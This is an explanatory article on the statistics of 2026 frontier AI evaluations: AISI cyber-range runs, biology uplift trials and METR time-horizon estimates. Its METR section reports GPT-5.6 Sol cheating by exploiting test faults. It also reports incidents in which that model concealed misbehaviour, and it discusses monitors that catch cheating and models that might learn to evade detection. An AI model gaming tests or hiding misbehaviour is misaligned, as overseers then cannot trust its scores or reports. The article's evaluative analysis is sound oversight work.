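Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget, and neither finished the attack. To find how high their true success rates could plausibly be, look for the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This one-sided 95% upper limit is a little lower than the top of the exact interval in the table above because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Kaur's calculation for 520 clean prompts used the same formula.

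| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 299 | just under 1% | under 0.001% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of one in four. If the true rate were 5%, all ten runs would fail about 60% of the time. Four of the other models in AISI's April comparison had only five runs at the full budget, so the upper limit on their success rates is 45%.

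Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 runs, or up to 5.9 billion tokens, and getting it below 1% takes 299. How low the limit needs to be depends on how many attempts an attacker could afford. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a developer that wants to rule out a capability should decide which success rate would worry it before choosing how many runs to pay for.

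The upper limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, including its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) gives a further analysis of The Last Ones with five models. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens, so the 26% limit for Opus 4.6 may not hold at 200 million. Progress had levelled off for the other two models, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but short of all 32 steps.

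A failure on Cooling Tower in April was even harder to interpret, because AISI didn't give the number of attempts in its post and readers couldn't calculate an upper limit. A different version succeeded in May, which shows how quickly a finding of "could not complete" can go out of date, even when the developer hasn't announced a new model. Because the versions differed, the May success doesn't show that the April test missed anything.

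In other parts of their study, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. This rule is reasonable for tracking how many tasks each generation of models can handle reliably, but it would be too lenient as a test for danger. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed fewer than twice in five runs about 53% of the time, and the testers would then record the task as out of reach.

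### More runs or more networks

If AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones another thousand times, it would know the success rate on that network very precisely. But the threat is to other people's networks, some of which will be easier for the model and some harder.

Miller's paper separates these two sources of error. If a test has *n* independently chosen tasks and the model attempts each one *K* times, the variance of its average score is

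(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Here *B* is the variance between tasks, which arises because some tasks are harder for the model than others. *W* is the average variance within a task, which arises because the model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. More runs per task reduce only *W*/*K*, while more tasks reduce the whole expression.

Miller works through a case in which the model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. *B* is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. The same figures give these typical errors (standard deviations) for four possible tests:

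| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Typical error in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |

Making ten times as many runs on a single task hardly reduces the error, but spreading the original ten runs over ten tasks halves it. Real networks may vary more or less than assumed here, but there is no way to tell from only one network.

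The 32 steps in The Last Ones don't amount to 32 separate tasks, because they all belong to one attack on one network and their results are likely to be correlated. A model that gets stuck early may never reach the later steps, and any quirk of the network could affect many steps.

Clustered standard errors adjust for this in much the same way as Kaur's correction for question families, but they estimate the correlation from the test results. When Miller applied them to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages, it nearly doubled. On another reading test, it rose by only about 10%, so an evaluator can't assume the same correction for every test.

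Clustered standard errors don't help if a test has only one group, such as attempts on a single network. The calculation compares each group's average with the overall average, and with one group these are the same. The standard error is therefore always zero, however much results vary between networks.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how far this can mislead. Qiu used results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. He repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a single repository and calculated intervals by a related method that resamples whole repositories. Those intervals never contained the full-benchmark score. When he drew 20 tasks from each of two repositories, 95% intervals contained it only 53% of the time.

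Qiu also measured how much the error grows when problems come from fewer sources. On a test that turns school mathematics questions into templates and varies the details, 100 problems from 100 templates gave a typical error of 2.7 points, while 100 problems from ten templates gave 9.2 points. Concentrating 40 tasks in two repositories had a smaller effect, raising the error from 7.1 to 9.0 points and making the 40 tasks about as informative as 26 random ones. How much a second network would add depends heavily on whether the two networks are as alike as two versions of a school mathematics problem or only as alike as two tasks from the same repository.

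The missing information can come from outside the test. Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench to predict how much the error would grow for a new one. When the tasks came from at least two repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the growth he measured for a typical system. Evaluators could in principle do the same with network attacks, but they would need results from enough networks, and AISI had only two in May. Qiu's corrected intervals were also still too narrow on the mathematics test when he scored a model by its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, which is the chance that matters to an attacker who can retry.

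AISI also has a wider set of shorter tests. McFadyen and colleagues count 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks. These tasks include many more weaknesses than a single network does, but they don't test whether a model can link dozens of steps together, which AISI built The Last Ones to test. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to cover more weaknesses has to do less testing of long attacks, and vice versa.

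New tasks can also distinguish two models faster than more runs of the same task. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times on The Last Ones and GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Several other benchmarks helped little because both models already scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI has since reported large gaps on newer, harder benchmarks, with the newer Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

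### Guidance from NIST and the institutes

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical report that distinguishes two things a test score might measure. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" as how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. NIST wants evaluators to say which one they mean, because the two need different calculations.

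The common formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy because it treats the choice of questions as a source of error, although the questions are fixed. It is valid for generalized accuracy if the questions are a fair sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general. The interval of 7% to 65% on The Last Ones is for accuracy on a benchmark with one item, and no calculation from those ten runs can produce a useful interval for networks in general.

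*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST report, recommends making the assumptions explicit in a statistical model. It demonstrates a kind of statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. When tried on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions.

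Evaluators can also use such a model to decide whether to add questions or repeat runs. In one of NIST's examples, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore be more useful for the table task, while repeating runs would be relatively more useful for the logic task.

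In January, NIST had also released a draft on the wider process of automated testing. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, for both language models and agents that use tools. The practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments until 31 March.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI, published advice that builds on the NIST draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends a varied set of test items and a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. It also recommends choosing the number of items and the number of runs together, to balance precision against cost. This is sound advice for question-and-answer tests,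 but the document puts tests of agents outside its scope, though it notes that many of the same practices apply to them. The Last Ones is a test of agents, and of the kind for which extra items are hardest to produce.

AISI follows the same principles when it has enough tasks. It estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, and calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, which captures the two kinds of variation in Miller's formula. It leaves the simulated networks out of those estimates because it has only two. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, likewise left The Last Ones out of their task-by-task comparison because it is a single task.

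They also recommend reporting performance at a range of token budgets instead of only one, and comparing models at the same budget. For Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, a report that followed all this advice would give zero successes in ten runs and an upper limit of 26% on the success rate, and would specify that these results apply to this network, without defenders, at 100 million tokens. It would add that the model was still making progress when the tokens ran out.

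## Two trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

Testing whether AI helps people requires recruiting participants, which costs far more than extra runs of a model. Two trials from 2025 differed widely in length and task. In one, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and those with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without it. In the other, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people without it.

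### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited adults around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They were new to laboratory work but weren't a cross-section of the public. About four in five were undergraduates, half came from the biological sciences, and those who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, against a population average of 100.

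All participants had four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples didn't.

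The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, with a full set of equipment and almost no instructions. Three core tasks, done with harmless materials, together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as the primary endpoint, the outcome that serves as a trial's main test. A trial with many outcomes will often produce an impressive one by luck, and registering the primary endpoint in advance prevents researchers from choosing that one afterwards.

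Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
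| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

These figures count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failing any task they hadn't already completed. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the other group succeeded at growing cells. If AI made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this favourable to AI (the p-value) would be 0.025. Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing four tasks as secondary outcomes, because they considered each a distinct skill. The simplest adjustment would lower the usual significance cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result doesn't meet. AI probably helped with growing cells, but this is weaker evidence than a significant result on the primary outcome would have been.

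The researchers also replaced their planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and lowered the amount of virus that participants had to produce. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

### How many people a trial needs

With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. For 80% power, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

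(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power, respectively. Success rates of 0.05 and 0.10 give 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. That is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

The rarer success is, the more people it takes to detect a doubling:

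| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. This reduces the 430 to about 340, still far more participants than they had. They had planned for a case close to the last row, because their pilot work suggested that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than expected, and only 6.6% finished without AI. Using that rate, the researchers estimated afterwards that they had 36% power to detect a rise to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a rise to about 17%.

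Five people in the internet-only group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. If 12 had finished, the AI group's success rate would have been well over twice the other group's, and the paper would still have reported no significant difference. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

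The confidence interval is therefore more informative than the phrase "no significant difference". It allows for anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. In percentage points, it runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes both the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain that experts and practised forecasters had predicted on average.

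Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people might try. If a thousand people attempted something at which 5% normally succeed, a rise to 10% would mean 50 more successes. Larger effects would be more alarming and are easier to detect. Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A trial of this size would almost certainly detect a fivefold rise from a starting rate of 6.6%.

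A trial can also have the opposite problem, that nearly everyone succeeds. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). The tasks were fairly basic, and even the people without AI did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help.

### An estimate made after the results

Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model estimates the effect on each task partly from the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, was 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the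 probability that AI helps at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

This analysis makes better use of the data, since 95 people succeeded at growing cells and only nine finished the core sequence. But the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and the paper labels it post hoc. They compared several versions of the model and selected one by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting, which is reasonable but not the same as committing to an analysis beforehand. The 1.42 figure also extends the results from five tasks to untested ones. It's a useful best guess, but it can't replace the primary endpoint.

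The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. But the steps depended on one another, like the 32 steps of The Last Ones, so these results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. To account for this, the researchers analysed the furthest step each person reached, and found a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. Most likely, AI helped more people start and get further, but did not help enough of them finish for the trial to detect a difference.

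### Two days to write a plan

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial of this kind for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. Anthropic had described the trial in the Claude Opus 4 system card that May. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

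| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the capability, and released the model under stronger safeguards.

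That caution was statistically justified. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift is about 1.7× to 3.8×, and the 2.8× threshold is well inside it. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.1× to 2.6×, which is below the threshold. This fits Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently.

The upper threshold of 5× made less sense for this test because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect average score would have been a 4× uplift. Anthropic had taken its thresholds from an analysis of real-world risk and applied similar ones to a test with a maximum score.

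A group of nine was enough to detect the effect because the gap between the Opus 4 and control groups was 38 points, about three times the spread within either group. Grading the plans also captured partial progress. Every plan contained at least one critical failure, so if Anthropic had counted only plans without one, all three groups would have scored zero.

More participants would still have made the result easier to generalize. A group of nine may by chance include several people who write good plans with or without AI, and Anthropic didn't explain in its account of the trial how it assigned people to groups. It warned that written trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

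### Later trials with experts

Anthropic later tested whether its models helped experts. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol for recreating a difficult virus. Anthropic had registered two warning signs in advance, an uplift of more than 2× or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The results were 1.97× and 5.8 failures, so neither threshold was crossed, though uplift came close.

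Here is how the groups with AI did in three rounds of this trial, using the figures that Anthropic gave in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The card's figures for Opus 4.5 differ slightly from the 0.668 and 5.8 in that model's own card. A bigger problem is that groups with more days did better. Opus 4.6 might be less helpful than Opus 4.5, or its users may have done worse because they had one day less. Anthropic acknowledged that the differing conditions could explain some of the gap. Comparing each group with a control group that had the same amount of time, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, largely solves this problem, but using a fixed limit on critical failures doesn't.

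In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also lowered that limit from 4.5 failures to 1.8, which it thought better reflected how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a real laboratory. Opus 4.6 met neither threshold. The next model in the series of tests, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 failures according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on its system card. That result would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. The new threshold may well be better, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. Still, Anthropic made a registered warning harder to trigger shortly before one of its models would have triggered it, and outsiders have good reason to ask for a detailed justification when that happens.

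A separate trial for Opus 4.6 gave 20 molecular biology PhDs up to 20 hours to propose new biological methods. People with AI scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders didn't broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that the two models are equally helpful.

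By June 2026, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model offered limited help to people without weapons expertise. It was less certain how much the model might speed up experts.

### Plans, hands-on work and time

Claude Opus 4 was in both of the 2025 trials. It looked very useful in one, while AI made little measurable difference in the other, possibly because a person can write a much better plan with AI and still fail to carry it out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

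The laboratory trial was closer to real work, but it left out other obstacles. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A written plan can cover the whole process, including how to get materials, but graders can only judge whether it looks workable.

Results for novices don't transfer easily to experts. An expert can spot a bad suggestion that a novice may follow for days, and can then ask a better question. So AI might help experts more, though they also need less help. The two groups also pose different threats, since there are far more novices but experts start much closer to success.

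Both kinds of trial measure what people get from a model, which may be less than the model can do. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for advice, although they couldn't count images sent to Claude. Heavier users of AI weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, so more prompting alone might not have helped. But people may get better at using models, and other companies may build tools that make the models more useful.

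By then the models will have changed too. The researchers gave participants access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39-day trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. When the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Participants could also switch freely between companies' models, so the trial couldn't show how much any one model helped. Anthropic's trial was much smaller, but it gave the company an estimate for the model it was about to release.

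### Acting before the evidence is complete

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's authors, argues for acting early in an article for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Safeguards also take months to build. A company that waits for a large trial to show danger before it starts building them may release several more models in the meantime. A small trial that shows a large effect is reasonable grounds for preparing safeguards, and perhaps for switching them on.

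The case against strengthening safeguards because of a small trial is that its results can be misleading about what matters. The laboratory result suggests that tests of knowledge, and perhaps written plans, make AI look more useful to novices than it is. Stronger safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. If developers add restrictions after every worrying score, they may hinder useful research because of plans that nobody could carry out.

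I would give the first argument more weight when the decision is easy to reverse, because a company can relax its safeguards after a better trial.

By contrast, a small trial that finds no uplift, such as Anthropic's eight-person pilot, gives a company very little reason to leave safeguards out.

Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. If a large trial then shows more uplift than the quick tests suggested, the developer can tighten the model's safeguards. This doesn't work if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

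## One model, three estimates of how long a task it can complete

The biology trials measured how much AI helps a person. A further concern in AI research is that a model could do the work itself and greatly speed up the development of its successors. METR tests for this by giving models software and research tasks to do on their own and estimating how long a task they can complete. In June 2026 it got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) considered none of the three robust, but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

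### From human working times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR times the tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise the ordinary mean. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Somebody who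 already knew the project would probably be quicker.

The model then makes six independent runs at each task. METR plots its success against the logarithm of the human time and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

The time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. Fitting adjusts both numbers to match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible.

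For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about half an hour. Those two estimates give a *b* of about 0.82. The model would then succeed on 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 24% of tasks four times as long, which would take a person nearly 11 hours. The curve falls so gradually that results on tasks far from the horizon still affect where it crosses 50%.

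A model with a 50% success rate may also do much better on some tasks than on others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly samples task families (groups of similar tasks) at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Resampling whole families accounts for the correlation between similar tasks.

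### What to do with a run that cheated

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects METR's own set-up.

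| How METR treats a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating attempts as successes instead of failures raises the estimate from 11.3 hours to 270, a factor of about 24. The interval under the standard rule is wide, with an upper end eight times its lower end, but 270 hours is nearly seven times that upper end. The choice also affects how the model ranks against competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

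The way testers score just three runs can change the estimate more than fourfold. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four, fails three and gets a passing score by cheating on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers leave those runs out and 70% if it counts as success. On a curve as steep as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, those rates correspond to horizons of about 10, 23 and 45 hours.

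The confidence interval can't include this uncertainty, because METR applies the same scoring rule each time it resamples. More tasks and runs would make each of the three estimates more precise without showing which one to use.

Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work, so the remaining data put practically no upper limit on the model's ability. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will also make it look better than it is.

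The standard rule seems the most sensible of the three for judging automated research, since a company gains little from a program that only appears to work. It could still understate the model's ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no way to cheat. The rule could also overstate that ability, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. Counting known cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing score by any means. That may matter to someone worried about hacking or sabotage, but it's poor evidence that the model can do research.

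The same choice had made much less difference seven months earlier. METR checked 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Both figures are well inside the confidence interval, and METR said the difference wouldn't change its conclusions. METR also reported that the monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models. Kaur says laboratories almost never publish this kind of detection rate.

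Other choices changed that model's estimate too. Leaving out seven tasks that METR considered faulty raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex software instead of METR's, the estimate fell below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. A report should therefore state the scoring rule, task list and agent software beside any horizon. It should also show the results under other reasonable choices, as METR did for both models.

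### Too few long tasks

METR would have struggled to find an upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol even if there had been no cheating. To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, testers need tasks that the model often fails. If it solves nearly every task, its horizon could be slightly longer than the longest tasks or much longer.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, and METR estimated that 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26, so the top of the scale depends largely on judgements about how long the work would take. If the long tasks really took half as long as METR thought, the horizons of the best models would fall by a similar proportion, and resampling wouldn't reveal the error because all the long tasks would share it.

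The January suite was still an improvement, with more than twice as many long tasks as the earlier one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimates also changed, and METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model and basic method were the same.

Models improved faster than METR could add tasks. By February, METR described the new suite as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned publicly that the measurement was extremely noisy. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. A forum critique, *How to game the METR plot*, says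 that a model's estimate may rise a lot if it gets a few of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting.

Since May, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above 16 hours, and so is much of the interval around the lowest estimate.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that longer tasks haven't solved the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new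 tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results are more relevant to automated research than results from another long coding task would be, because researchers have to decide what is worth testing. The finding about test design is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff would find a colleague's proposal useful. Still, it suggests that a model with a very long time horizon on coding tasks wouldn't necessarily be able to run a research programme.

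### How METR reached a conclusion anyway

METR had no reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore believed that the model was not "significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" in software and research, and so concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

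This argument also assumes that the best existing models weren't close to automating research either, which METR left mostly implicit in its June report. METR had better evidence for this than a single test. In February and March it had studied the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* lists the evidence on capabilities: information from the companies about their use of AI agents, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and public information about how models perform in real work. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker when a task required strategic judgement.

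The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of those models is weaker. After its own measurement failed, METR had to rely more heavily on scores from OpenAI, whose model it was assessing. The trend is independent of OpenAI, but it is a weak guide to any one model because a sudden improvement would depart from it. METR had acknowledged in November 2025 that it couldn't rule out such a departure. Its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol is still plausible, because a model would have to be dramatically better than its competitors to fully automate research, and OpenAI would have had to overlook or conceal that.

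METR said it was "especially uncertain" about the time horizon and did "not believe" that the model would enable full automation. It gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether it put the chance that it was wrong at 1% or 15%.

METR's conclusion is also a weaker claim than OpenAI's own rating. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's statement is compatible with that rating but doesn't confirm it, because a model could be above High and still well below Critical.

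METR had given a fuller argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also tried to cover the following six months of development. It was looking for AI that would make researchers more than ten times as fast. It estimated how quickly the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and allowed for the possibility that the company had equally capable models internally 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for such a speed-up. Models also tended to do worse in real work than on benchmarks, and people would still need to spend time checking their code.

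By June, that argument could no longer be made in the same form. The estimate of 11.3 hours was below 20 hours, but its confidence interval reached 40 hours even with all detected cheating counted as failure.

METR didn't name a score that would have changed its mind about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning implies that benchmark results far above those of other leading models would have. Under STREAM's criterion on falsification, an implied answer would probably earn no credit.

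METR was more explicit about what would make it worry about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become *more* concerned if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

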